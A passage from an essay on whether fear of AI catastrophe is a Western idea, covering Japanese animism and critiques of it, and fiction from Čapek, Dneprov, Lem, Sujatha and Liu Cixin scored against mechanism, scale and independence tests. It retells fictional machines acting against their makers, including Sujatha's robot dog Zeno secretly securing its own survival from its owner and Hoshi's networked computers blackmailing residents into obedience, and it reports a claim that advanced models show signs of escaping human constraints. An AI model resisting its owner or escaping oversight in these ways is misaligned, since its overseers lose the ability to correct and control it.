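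A looser form of the argument doesn't need a chain. In literary studies, monster theory holds that a monster embodies the fears and desires of the culture that invented it. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) applies this theory to AI and gives two Western films, *I, Robot* and *Eagle Eye*, as examples of machines that set out to drive humans to extinction. But the central computer in *I, Robot* wants to rule people for their own protection, and the one in *Eagle Eye* plots to kill the leaders of the US government. Some of the uniformity that critics find in Western stories may therefore come from inaccurate summaries.

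### Shelley's plot and the risk argument

In the novel, a student called Victor Frankenstein builds a creature stronger and hardier than any human, and runs away in disgust when it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family in a cottage, who drive it out when it shows itself. It murders Victor's young brother, then asks Victor for a female companion and promises to take her to South America and leave people alone. Victor starts building the companion but tears her apart before he finishes. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's best friend and his bride.

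In *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor's reasons for destroying the creature's companion closely resemble modern worries about AI. He reflects that she would be a thinking being and might refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. He also fears that the pair would have children, and that "a race of devils" might threaten humanity's survival. This warning about existential risk doesn't depend on any religious rule. If creatures stronger than people can multiply, and their maker can't decide in advance what they will want, people have a reason to be afraid.

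The rest of the plot is very different. The creature starts out kind and becomes violent because everyone rejects it. "I was benevolent and good," it tells Victor; "misery made me a fiend." In Noema, the historian of science Amanda Rees reads the book as the story of a man who failed to care for his offspring. On that reading, Victor could have prevented the killings by showing the creature affection, whereas kindness would not make Bostrom's paperclip maker any less dangerous. The creature wants love and then revenge, not the world's resources, and at the end it promises to burn itself to death. Someone who had simply borrowed Shelley's plot would expect a mistreated AI to hate its makers.

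Stories about servants who do exactly as they are told are a better literary match for AI misalignment. In Yudl Rosenberg's tales of the Prague golem, published in 1909, the rabbi's wife tells the golem to fetch water, and he floods the house because nobody tells him to stop. Goethe's 1797 poem about the sorcerer's apprentice has the same plot with a broom. It goes back to Lucian, a second-century Syrian who wrote in Greek and set the story in Egypt. The golem and the broom are dangerous because their instructions leave out something any person would have understood, not because they bear a grudge. Lucian would be a better starting point for critics who trace the fear of AI to literature, but his origins and the story's Egyptian setting make it harder to call the source Western.

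### The Japanese contrast at its strongest

The literary argument depends on a comparison between cultures. If every culture told frightening stories about artificial beings, a taboo found in only some cultures could not be the cause of those stories. Japan is the usual example of a culture that tells friendly ones.

Joi Ito's essay for MIT Media Lab, which Green Shinto's *Robot animism* dates to July 2018, gives a religious reason and a historical one. The religious reason is Shinto animism, which extends to tools and does not treat humans as special. A Japanese professor made this case at a meeting Ito attended in the late 1980s, and showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was treated as a colleague. The historical reason is slavery. Planters and traders who lived off enslaved people feared an uprising, and Ito suspects that this fear contributes to the Western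 fear of robots. He says Japan also had something like slavery, but never on an industrial scale.

Comics and cartoons are also part of the argument. Astro Boy, the boy robot Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s, has human feelings and fights crime and injustice. The city of Niiza, near Tokyo, has registered him as a resident.

Frédéric Kaplan, who worked at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, made the philosophical case in "Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?" (2004). In its conclusion, quoted in Blair's *The Psychology Behind Our Feelings About Robots*, he argued that Westerners understand themselves by comparison with machines. Each new machine that does something only people could do is therefore both fascinating and frightening, because it takes away part of what made people special. In Japan, he argued, the line between natural and artificial matters less, and people see building machines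 as a way to look for the laws of nature. Jan Krikke's argument about the Western concept of mind is similar. MacDorman and his co-authors add that Buddhist and neo-Confucian thinkers never put the Earth at the centre of the universe or separated mind from matter, so people in Japan had less self-importance to lose.

Two Japanese engineers expressed this outlook memorably. Makoto Nishimura, a biologist by training, built a large, gentle robot called Gakutensoku in 1928, partly in reply to *R.U.R.* He wrote that year that if humans are the children of nature, then the artificial humans they make are "nature's grandchildren". Masahiro Mori, a roboticist and practising Buddhist, published *The Buddha in the Robot* in 1974. In *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori’s Buddhist Inspired Concept of “The Uncanny Valley”*, Borody (2013) explains that Mori extends to robots the compassion people owe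 to all living things, because robots also share in the Buddha-nature.

These ideas are attractive and probably describe how some Japanese engineers think about their work. But nearly all of them are about how people should regard robots and whether robots threaten human dignity, not what a very capable machine would do. A machine could have the wrong goal even if people regarded it as a grandchild of nature.

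Mori's work is also mixed evidence. In 1970 he described the uncanny valley, the sudden unease people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. He had felt it himself with an artificial hand made in Vienna. He advised making robots less lifelike to avoid the problem, which suggests he expected people in Japan to feel this unease too. He also read Western books, and in 1961 he was entranced by a Japanese translation of *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the new science had great possibilities for evil as well as good.

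Kaplan's method of comparison is flawed. In the abstract, Kaplan calls the article "a preliminary exploration" and proposes to survey the main Western myths and novels about artificial beings, but only "several aspects" of Japanese culture. A fair test would compare Western stories with Japanese ones.

### Tools, computers and telephones that turn on people

In the *Tsukumogami-ki*, a tale from Japan's Muromachi period (1336–1573), household tools take revenge. According to the tale, a tool acquires a spirit after a hundred years, so people throw out their old things at the new year to avoid trouble. One year the discarded tools meet and complain that they served their owners faithfully and ended up in the street for cattle to kick. A string of prayer beads advises them to forgive, and the others beat it. They turn themselves into monsters, settle behind a hill near the capital, and carry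 off people and animals to eat. Buddhist guardian spirits finally defeat them, and they repent, become monks and attain enlightenment.

This tale does not fit the animism explanation well. Its tools have spirits, as Ito's professor said they would, but this makes them dangerous, because people can offend objects that have feelings. The monsters set up a shrine of their own, reasoning that Japan is a land of the gods. The tale has more in common with *Frankenstein* than with the risk argument, since its tools want revenge for neglect, but Japanese storytellers created it centuries before anyone in Japan could have read Shelley. The story is still in circulation. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Geistergeschichten werden durch künstliche Intelligenz plötzlich aktuell*, links these hundred-year-old objects to AI for readers of a German news site about Japan.

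Tezuka himself wrote a bleak story about computers. *Phoenix: Future*, which he drew in 1967 and 1968, is set in the year 3404, when the last humans live in five underground cities ruled by computers. The computers of two cities reach opposite conclusions about a dispute and go to war when neither gives way, and nuclear explosions destroy all five cities. One man, whom the phoenix has made immortal, waits billions of years for life to evolve again. People die because they have handed over their most important decisions and can't take them back, not because the computers are malicious. The new beginning resembles the cycles of Hindu and Buddhist texts more than the single ending of the Bible, but the catastrophe is still total for the people of 3404.

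Fifteen years later Tezuka told the New York Times that the Japanese had "none of the doubting attitude toward robots" found in the West. Ito and many others have quoted this remark, but it should count for less as evidence than Tezuka's own comics.

Shinichi Hoshi, who wrote more than a thousand very short stories, imagined a quieter disaster in *Koe no ami* ("The Net of Voices", 1970). The residents of an apartment building do almost everything by telephone, from shopping to asking for advice. The computers on the network, which hold everyone's secrets, begin making calls of their own and use those secrets to keep people obedient. By the end the residents are calm and fairly content, but they no longer control anything important. Humanity survives, but a permanent loss of control like this would also be an existential catastrophe.

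Even the friendly examples have dark elements. Ito opens his essay with *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, an animated series that he says he grew up watching, although he was born in 1966 and it was first broadcast in 1995. He says it made children giddy with dreams of becoming bionic superheroes, but its 1997 film ending dissolves almost the whole human race into a single shared mind. Astro Boy's origin is close to Shelley's plot, since a scientist builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him, but in his story a second scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, looks after him. *The Uncanny and the Robot in the Astro Boy Episode “Franken”* (Buljan, 2009) analyses a 2003 episode in which people flee in horror from a robot named Franken, who is only searching for a lost friend and some spare parts.

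As that name suggests, some of these stories have Western ancestors. The first Japanese translation of *Frankenstein* came out in 1889, and *Japan's Frankenstein* finds that the publishers meant the translation to be educational. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924. Tezuka and Hoshi could have taken ideas from either work, so the idea of AI catastrophe may still have begun in the West. But their stories refute the claim that Shinto or Buddhism made the idea hard to imagine or enjoy, since Tezuka is Japan's most famous comic artist and *Phoenix* is among his most admired works.

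### The objection to animism

In September 2026 the Tokyo writer Jay Allen wrote that he cringed at the theory that Shinto makes the Japanese love AI. Allen (2026), in *Japan Doesn't Love AI As Much As You Think It Does*, says the theory has "a stiff whiff of Orientalism", the habit of treating Asian people as exotic and fundamentally different. He points out that AI is popular in the United States too, and nobody explains this by Puritan ideas of good and evil. He also quotes a Japanese student who was mortified that her father had used ChatGPT to turn a family photograph into a cartoon. One embarrassed student proves little, but people who explain Japanese behaviour by ancient religion do often apply a double standard, explaining American behaviour by prices and advertising.

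In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi argues that historians know little about early Shinto, and that the picture of it as a peaceful religion of nature owes a great deal to Japanese public intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. He cites the scholar of religion Inken Prohl, who thinks it highly improbable that "animistic" usefully describes what the ancient Japanese believed. He concludes that "techno-animism" is a belief about what other people believe. Ito's essay calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, a small example of the confusion. Japan has had no official religion since the Allied occupation abolished state Shinto in 1945.

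Gygi also re-examines the anecdotes and notes that factories dropped their ceremonies for new robots as robots became common. Several scholarly articles cite a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as an example of Shinto animism, although the robot was Buddhist. Its makers told a reporter that it never forgot an anniversary, never made a mistake and cost the customer nothing.

Some people in Gygi's examples like robots for a reason that contradicts animism. A disabled visitor to an exhibition wept with joy because a female android looked at them steadily and they knew it was not secretly judging them. A friend of Gygi's found small dancing robots cuter than children because the robots had no ego and wanted nothing. Both were comfortable because they believed the robots had no inner life. They would lose that comfort if they discovered that a machine had aims of its own, as the risk argument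 supposes.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson is harder to place in this dispute than her reputation as a critic suggests. According to the publisher's description of her book *Robo sapiens japanicus*, she attacks publicity that passes off real robots as the equals of fictional ones. A review in Anthropology Book Forum reports her view that Japan's robots and robot policies are not socially innovative at all. But in 2010 she wrote that robots are living things within the Shinto universe, and Gygi singles her out for repeating the point in article after article. Her criticism of the publicity could be right even if her claim about Shinto is wrong.

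Some Japanese people also tell the animism story, so it isn't simply a Western invention. Yokogao's *Decoding Japan’s Friendly Relationship With Robots Through Emi Kusano’s ‘Techno-Animism’* quotes the Japanese artist Kusano, who says that all things have souls, including technology. *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People* (Takanishi, 2011), a roboticist's own account, has sections on Japan's historically peaceful character and the Japanese feeling of gratitude towards everything. Such statements are better evidence of how some Japanese people like to describe their country than of what motivates them. MacDorman and his co-authors report that in earlier interviews, many Japanese robotics researchers offered Shinto animism as the reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally. Mori and the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro,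 interviewed in 2017, dismissed the Shinto explanation.

### Jobs, ministries and the war

Employment practices explain much of Japan's friendliness toward robots, without any appeal to belief in spirits. Many large Japanese companies offered employment for life, so when they installed robots they retrained workers instead of dismissing them. MacDorman and his co-authors report that by 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States, and that few people had lost a job to one. American car workers in the 1980s had good reason to fear that robots would take their jobs.

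The government had its own reasons to promote robots. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) reports that the economy ministry expected robots to dominate world markets as Japanese cars once had, and mentions a 2009 bestseller whose title promised that robots would rescue Japan. Under Innovation 25, an official plan from 2007, the government aimed to put humanoid robots in every home and school by 2025. Japan's population was ageing, and some planners preferred robot carers to large numbers of foreign ones. Gygi argues that describing the Japanese as robot-friendly animists supports this policy, because it makes a robot seem more Japanese than a Filipino nurse.

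The Second World War may be the most important reason for Japan's later friendliness toward robots. Before 1945, Borody notes, Japan used technology for conquest, and its writers alternated between hopeful and fearful visions of machines. The 1947 constitution then renounced war, and Japanese engineers built robots for factories and later for homes, while the American and Soviet governments funded robotics largely for military use. Religion alone can't explain the friendliness, because Japan had Shinto and Buddhism both before and after 1945, yet its writers' mood changed a great deal.

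These explanations account for attitudes to factory robots and mechanical pets better than for attitudes to superintelligence, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes. It is also unclear how large a difference there is to explain. Syrdal and his co-authors found the Japanese more likely than the British to volunteer something negative about humanoid robots, but Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, found the British more negative.

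Ito's slavery argument is partly right. Čapek took the word "robot" from a Czech word for forced labour, and his robots rebel as an exploited class, so some Western robot stories are clearly about revolt by the oppressed. But the fear of such a revolt is not unique to Jewish and Christian cultures. Pagan Rome fought three wars against rebel slaves, and in the ninth century enslaved East Africans in southern Iraq fought the Abbasid caliphs for fourteen years. The argument for AI risk also does not depend on machines being oppressed.

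### Images and beliefs

Stories are good evidence of what people in a given place could imagine. A comics reader in Osaka in 1968 could picture computers destroying humanity, and American children of the 1970s could picture a loyal robot from *Star Wars*. Such images can affect judgement, because people tend to rate an event as more likely when an example comes easily to mind. A viewer of *The Terminator* may overestimate the danger of AI for this reason, or may underestimate it because he associates the danger with the film's metal skeletons and sees nothing like them in real life.

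It takes a different kind of evidence to show that these images are why a particular person believes in the risk. A researcher would need to know whether the person came to believe in it before or after seeing the film, and whether finding a mistake in the argument would change their mind. Asking people isn't enough. When several Japanese robotics professors and students said that the robot heroes of childhood comics had drawn them into the field, some of their colleagues didn't believe them.

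Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence, and complained that discussions of AI so often began with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A critic could fairly answer that Yudkowsky read a lot of science fiction when he was young and can't be certain it didn't influence him. A reader who grew up with *Astro Boy* and feels sure that the machines will be kind can't rule out that influence either.

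## Warnings written outside the English-speaking world

The Japanese stories don't refute the claim that the fear began in the West, because their authors may have borrowed from Western sources. Three tests can help find a warning that could refute it.

To pass the mechanism test, an author has to explain why an artificial thing would become dangerous, so a monster that attacks only because it is a monster doesn't count. The scale test requires a loss of control over a whole society or the human race, not just a death in the laboratory. An author passes the independence test only if they could not have taken the idea from Western or English-language sources. This test is hard to pass for anyone who wrote after about 1900, because translations had reached most literate countries by then. Failing it doesn't prove that an author borrowed the idea, since they may never have read the books available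 to them.

An early warning in English provides a comparison for those written elsewhere. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than people and would one day be their masters. He recommended destroying all of them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve to Victorian England, where discussion of machines making machines combined with the theory of evolution that Charles Darwin published in 1859.

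The idea of self-copying machines is a little older than the fear of them. In 1833 John Adolphus Etzler, a German inventor who had moved to the United States, proposed machines that would build more machines and multiply tenfold every year. Taylor recounts in *An Afterword to “Rise of the Self-Replicators”* (2024) that Etzler expected a world without work or money within ten years.

### The grinding stones of the Popol Vuh

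The Popol Vuh is the creation story of the K'iche' Maya of Guatemala. In it, the gods carve people out of wood. These people can talk, but they have no blood and no memory of the god called Heart of Sky. The gods send a flood. Then, in the translation in Rebus Community's *The Popul Vuh*, birds tear out the people's eyes, and their plates, cups, dogs and hens gather to abuse them. The grinding stones complain that the people tormented them day and night.

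The story passes the scale test, since a whole race of people perishes. It very probably passes the independence test too, although Oregon State University's *Mesoamerican Creation Narrative* notes that an anonymous K'iche' author wrote the text down around 1550, after the Spanish conquest, in the alphabet that missionaries had brought. He could have heard of Noah, so the flood in the story may come from the Bible. But the Bible has no kitchen utensils that attack people, and centuries before Columbus, Moche artists in northern Peru painted weapons and clothes with arms and legs overpowering people.

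The story fails the mechanism test because it gives no reason to think a better grinding stone would be more dangerous than a worse one. The stones take revenge for being used, much as the discarded Japanese tools take revenge for being thrown away, and the gods had already decided to get rid of the wooden people.

The wooden people are a closer parallel to AI than the stones. The gods who made them wanted creatures who would remember their makers. In the version that Delahoyde and Hughes quote, the creatures instead "just went and walked wherever they wanted". That is misalignment, but the gods can scrap a failed attempt and start again, whereas the fear about AI is that its makers won't be able to.

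### Čapek's factory

The first important twentieth-century story of machines that build their own kind was Hungarian. In Frigyes Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), Gulliver reaches a planet of musical machines that assemble one another in a factory, with six or seven working on each new one. Taylor notes that Karinthy had translated Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* a couple of years earlier, so the book openly draws on an English source. It is also not much of a warning, since Gulliver thinks the machines' way of reproducing is more reliable than ours.

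Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) warns that artificial workers could destroy humanity. On a remote island, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes workers of artificial flesh, which are so cheap that everyone buys them. Governments use them as soldiers, and people stop working and then stop having children. Helena, a visitor who marries the general manager, persuades one of the scientists to make some robots more like humans, hoping that humans and robots will understand each other better. The altered robots lead a revolt in which robots kill everyone on Earth except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands.

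Čapek's play fully passes the scale test. Its account of the mechanism is uneven, but its portrayal of the market is very good. The managers know the robots are becoming dangerous, but customers and shareholders want more of them, and nobody is in a position to stop. People who worry about a race between AI companies describe much the same problem.

The revolt is more conventional, because it depends on robots who resent their position. One of them, Radius, says he wants to be a master. The robots are not especially clever. Stepney (2019) quotes a line from the play saying that they could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but "never think of anything new for themselves". Čapek's robots win because there are many of them and people have armed them.

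Čapek's warning was not independent of Western culture. He had studied in Berlin and Paris, and he described his robots as a modern version of the golem. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early fiction about evolving machines, treats the writers of this period as following Butler, the economist Alfred Marshall and the novelist George Eliot. They did write later, but that does not show they had read those three. The English-speaking world certainly borrowed from Čapek. His play *R.U.R.* opened in New York in 1922 and in London in 1923, and it brought the word "robot" into English.

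### Crabs on the Island

Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a Soviet cybernetics specialist born in 1919 in what is now Dnipro, Ukraine. He published "Crabs on the Island" in a Moscow popular science magazine in 1958. An English translation appeared in 1968 in *The Molecular Cafe* (listed in The Mitr, 2019), an anthology from the Soviet publisher Mir.

Some retellings of the story are inaccurate. In Sokol (2023), a blog post, the robots are sent to the island to do construction work and then spread beyond it. In the complete text, published in Bulgarian as *Раци плъзват из острова*, they are a weapon being tested, and they never leave the island.

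A military engineer, Cookling, and his assistant Bud, a lieutenant who narrates the story, land with ten crates on a round island about three kilometres across. Most of the crates contain bars of iron, copper and zinc, which the men spend three days piling in heaps around the island. The last holds a metal crab that weighs about three kilograms and has a mirror on its back. It runs on sunlight, takes in seawater to charge its battery, and can turn sand into silicon. Cookling says he means to test Darwin's theory.

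The next morning there are two crabs at one of the heaps. They cut up the metal with electric sparks, feed it into their mouths, and assemble more crabs on little platforms under their bodies. Cookling explains that the machine's only purpose is to make more machines like itself. By evening there are eight. He expects 64 the day after and 512 the day after that, and more than ten million within ten days, which would take 30,000 tonnes of metal. The crabs could be dropped secretly in an enemy's country, where they would eat its tanks, guns and aircraft. He says there would be no metal left on Earth in a month.

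Bud immediately objects that when the crabs have finished the enemy's metal, they will crawl over the border for their own country's. Cookling replies that this is a separate question. He says the crabs could be given a code that would let anyone who knew it switch them off, but he has not built this into the crabs on the island.

On the fifth day Bud watches two crabs fight over a piece of zinc. The winner cuts up the loser and makes a new crab from the parts. Cookling is delighted. He says that no copy is perfect, and because each crab copies itself and not the original design, small differences will accumulate. The crabs that happen to be stronger or faster will dismantle the rest, and this competition will improve the weapon without any more design work from him.

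The crabs soon improve in ways Cookling had not asked for. Bud hits one with a crowbar and gets an electric shock, which he takes to be an evolved defence. Another comes into the tent at night and starts cutting open a can of drinking water. The men hide their tins of food in the sea. Cookling has designed the crabs to attack one another when given cobalt, so when all the bars are gone he throws them some, and a general war breaks out. Small, quick crabs appear that need no batteries. At sunset they stop moving, and slow giants half the height of a man eat them. Cookling frowns, because a slow giant is useless for sabotage.

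That night Bud wakes to screams and finds the engineer up to his chin in the sea, where the crabs have chased him. They ignore Bud, who reasons that they would have attacked him too if they had evolved a hatred of humans. Other crabs have found the tins and gutted every one.

In the landing scene that opens the story, reprinted in English as *Read “Crabs on the Island,” sixties Soviet sci-fi by Anatoly Dneprov* (2019), Cookling laughs and displays "a mouthful of false teeth". The teeth are metal, which explains why the crabs come after him. The next day a crab taller than Bud reaches Cookling as he lies under the sand, grips him by the neck and lifts him to its mouth. Bud climbs on its back and smashes the mirror. A spark jumps to Cookling's forehead, the claws open, and he falls dead.

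Dneprov passes the mechanism test better than anyone else considered here. Everything in his story follows from giving the machines a harmless-sounding purpose, a limited supply of what they need for it, and a way of changing that their maker does not control. The crabs kill a man because he is carrying some of the metal, and they ignore another man who tries to hurt them. The example is a little less clear because Cookling uses cobalt to start the war on purpose, but the fight over the zinc came first, and the cobalt makes the crabs attack each other rather than people.

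Two other details resemble current worries about AI. The safeguard is only a plan, and the man who could build it is too pleased with his results to bother. And Cookling wants a fast saboteur, but his selection process rewards survival on the island, so that is what he gets. Researchers who train AI systems by rewarding good results have the same problem when the measure they reward differs from what they intended.

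The crabs are far from superintelligent. They don't plan, and Bud calls the one that kills Cookling brainless. The risk argument assumes a machine that works out that resources and continued operation would help it reach its goal (instrumental convergence). In Dneprov's story, natural selection leads the crabs to pursue these things, and no crab has to understand why. Dneprov also did not believe that machines could think. In "The Game" (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to one another according to rules and translate a Portuguese sentence into Russian without knowing it. The professor who organised the game concludes that simulated thinking is not thinking. People often cite this view as a reason not to worry about runaway machines, but Dneprov held it and still wrote a story about them.

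Dneprov's story meets the criterion of scale, with a qualification. One man dies on a small island, and the threat to the world's metal appears only in Cookling's calculations and Bud's thoughts. Bud reflects that clever people waste their reason on harming one another, and that properly guided crabs could be used for mining. The characters have English names and work for an admiralty, so a Soviet reader would have taken the story as an attack on Western militarism, which was probably part of Dneprov's intention. But the danger doesn't depend on military use, since a mining crab with the same single purpose would also attack a foreman with metal teeth.

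It is hard to show that Dneprov's story was independent of Western ideas. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in 1949 how a machine could build a copy of itself from an encoded description. In 1956 Edward Moore described in Scientific American a machine that would sit at the edge of the sea, live on sunlight, water and minerals, and copy itself without limit, which is remarkably similar to Dneprov's crabs. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in Russian the same year as the story. A passage on Sokol's page also suggests that the story echoes the American writer Philip K. Dick, whose "Second Variety" (1953) has war robots designing new robots in underground factories. But Dick's robots disguise themselves as people in order to kill them, while Dneprov's have no interest in people.

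None of this proves that Dneprov borrowed the plot, but a man in his profession could easily have known of von Neumann's work, and he names Darwin on the first page. The fair conclusion is that he took the ingredients from international science, much of it English or American, and may have cooked them himself. (Von Neumann, for his part, grew up in Budapest.)

### Lem and the machine that lost interest

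Stanisław Lem read Dneprov and summarises the stadium experiment in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long book of speculation about the future of technology. In the same year he published *The Invincible*, a novel in which a spaceship's crew lands on a planet where abandoned machines have fought and evolved for ages. The winners are swarms of tiny metal flies that are almost mindless individually but together can erase people's memories. They clearly resemble Dneprov's crabs, and the idea may have travelled from Moscow to Kraków without passing through the West.

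The warning in *Summa Technologiae* is subtler. Lem imagines people letting a very capable machine regulate an economy or a whole society. The machine would be a black box, meaning that nobody could follow how it reached its decisions, but people would keep obeying it because its advice worked. They could end up under its rule, which Lem calls electrocracy, even though it had never conspired against anyone or wished to govern. He thought the familiar revolt of the robots was a naive picture of the danger.

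This passes the mechanism test and the scale test. A society that can neither understand its regulator nor do without it has lost control of its future, and may not notice. Hoshi, writing six years later, describes apartment dwellers who reach a similar condition through their telephones.

In *Golem XIV*, which Lem began publishing in 1973 and completed in 1981, the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth has no interest in military supremacy, and threats to dismantle it do not change its mind. It lectures scientists on the shortcomings of the human species and eventually falls silent. Lem's point is that its makers could create an intelligence greater than their own without being able to decide what it would care about. The book fails the scale test because there is no catastrophe, though a reader may feel that humanity was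 lucky in what this machine happened to prefer.

Lem's ideas about thinking machines clearly did not develop independently of English-language work. In the late 1940s he belonged to a circle in Kraków that received scientific books from America, and he worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. In the chapter of *Summa Technologiae* on thinking machines, he takes up the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's proposal for an amplifier of intelligence. Writing from behind the Iron Curtain, Lem took this English-language discussion further than most of the people who had started it.

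### A Tamil robot dog

Writers in India have long imagined machines that kill. The *Lokapannatti*, a Buddhist text written in Pali in medieval Burma, describes mechanical warriors guarding the Buddha's relics in India. It says the secret of making them came from a land called Roma, so its Asian author thought of dangerous robots as Western.

One modern example is *En Iniya Iyanthira* ("My Dear Machine"), which the Tamil writer Sujatha serialised in the 1980s. Sujatha was the pen name of S. Rangarajan, an engineer at a state-owned electronics company who supervised the design of India's voting machine. Ganapathy Doré explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Indian Fiction* that Sujatha wrote science fiction partly to show that Tamil could express modern science, and coined words where the language lacked them.

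The novel is set in 2021, when India is a surveillance state under a president called Jiva. Nila, whose husband has vanished after stumbling on secret information, joins a revolutionary named Ravi and grows fond of his robot dog, Zeno. Ravi draws her into a plot to kill Jiva, and Zeno helps her discover that Jiva is only a hologram. Ravi then installs Nila as president, intending to run things himself, but finds that Zeno has become cleverer than he is and is warning her about him. He takes the dog apart and has its chip burned, but Zeno has foreseen this and has already foiled Ravi's coup and arranged its own survival.

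The hero of Sujatha's book is Zeno, a machine that outgrows its owner, works against his plans and secretly makes sure that he can't destroy it. This is very close to what AI safety researchers fear. The book shows part of the mechanism, a machine acquiring aims and abilities that its owner did not intend, but Sujatha doesn't treat this as a danger. Ganapathy Doré reads Zeno as a symbol of India's ease in adopting AI. People in the book do lose control over their society, but they lose it to human villains who use machines to rule them.

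It is also doubtful that this warning arose independently of Western ideas. Ganapathy Doré compares the book with George Orwell's *1984*, and its author, an engineer writing about the Turing test and machine learning in the 1980s, had plainly read some English. The same doubt applies to Jayant Narlikar, an astrophysicist whose *The Return of Vaman* appeared in English in 1989. He had trained at Cambridge under Fred Hoyle, who also wrote science fiction.

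Sujatha also inspired *Endhiran* (2010), a Tamil film that drew huge audiences. An android falls in love with its maker's girlfriend. After a rival scientist gives it a destructive chip, it builds an army of copies of itself and terrorises Chennai. The copying is Dneprov's idea and the jealousy is closer to Shelley's, and audiences evidently followed both without trouble.

### Obedient wives and digital republics

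In *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, Yan Wu traces the theme in China from antiquity to the era of Deng Xiaoping. The usual starting point is a tale in the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist book, in which the craftsman Yan Shi shows King Mu a figure that walks, sings and dances. When the figure winks at the king's concubines, the furious king is about to have Yan Shi executed. Yan Shi hastily takes it apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint, and the king is impressed. The tale has no English-language source, but it doesn't explain how such machines could be dangerous or describe harm on a large scale.

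Wei Yahua's 1981 story, translated as "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus", comes closer to modern concerns. A scientist marries a robot wife who obeys him in everything, and he becomes lazy and tyrannical. One day, while drunk, he orders her to burn his research papers, and she does. This is misalignment like that in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", but the disaster is confined to one household, and Wei was responding to Asimov, whose laws of robotics the story invokes.

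*China 2185*, which Liu Cixin wrote in 1989 before he was famous, passes the scale test more convincingly. A young engineer scans six dead brains, including Mao Zedong's, and brings them back as computer programs. One of the others, an ordinary old man who dislikes how the country has changed, copies himself many millions of times and founds a republic inside the national computer network, where centuries pass in a few hours of outside time. The government ends the republic by cutting off the country's electricity.

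The mechanism in Liu's fiction is strong because software can copy itself with very few resources and run much faster than people can think. Present-day arguments for AI risk use both facts. But the minds in his fiction are human, with an old man's grievances, so the danger doesn't come from an alien goal. Liu has always been open about his debt to the English writer Arthur C. Clarke, whom he read in translation, so his work fails the independence test.

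### Scientists who signed, and a party journal

The same tests apply to people who sign warnings today, and they do worse on independence than the novelists. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Zhang signed that too, as did Andrew Yao, also of Tsinghua, who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

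Americans drafted both texts, so the signatures show that the signers endorsed the warnings, but not that they came up with them. Zhang and Yao also spent much of their careers in the United States, Zhang at Microsoft and Yao at universities such as Stanford and Princeton. Someone determined to defend the claim that the fear is Western could argue that they picked it up there. That argument is harder to make about Zeng, who earned his doctorate in Beijing.

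Their endorsement is still some evidence, though. An eminent scientist who reads an argument and publicly agrees that his own field might end in human extinction has some reason for doing so, and none of these three needed to please an audience in California. In March 2024 Zhang, Yao, Zeng and several colleagues met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Unlike the 2023 statement, which gives no mechanism for catastrophe, this list includes the one Dneprov used.

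In November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay meets both tests other than independence. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the moment when machines begin designing better machines, so the term is imported.

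The essay's appearance in Qiushi is surprising, because Chinese officials had dismissed the same fear as Western fearmongering two months earlier. The essay may partly serve Beijing's case for a larger say in global AI rules, and a party journal doesn't show what people in China think. Still, the party's own theorists have now published the idea, which makes it hard to call foreign to China.

### How the cases score

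| Case | Mechanism | Scale | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popol Vuh (written down about 1550) | No: revenge and divine punishment | Yes | Very probably |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Partly: market pressure, then resentment | Yes | No |
| Dneprov, "Crabs on the Island" (1958) | Yes: copying, scarcity and selection | Threatened, not shown | Doubtful |
| Lem, *Summa Technologiae* (1964) | Yes: dependence on a black box | Yes | No |
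| Lem, *Golem XIV* (1973–81) | Yes: makers can't set the machine's aims | No | No |
| Sujatha, *En Iniya Iyanthira* (1980s) | Partly: the machine outgrows its owner | No: people cause the harm | Doubtful |
| Liu Cixin, *China 2185* (1989) | Yes: fast, cheap copying | Yes, for one country | No |
| Chinese signatories (2023, 2025) | None in the 2023 sentence | Yes | No: endorsement |
| Qiushi essay (2026) | Yes: intelligence explosion | Yes | Unlikely |

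No case passes all three tests, and none with a real mechanism is as early as Butler's. The claim that the fear began in Europe therefore holds, but the claim that it began in California is wrong by about a century. The first warning arguably came from the English-speaking world, though much of what people now picture when they think of the danger came through Prague.

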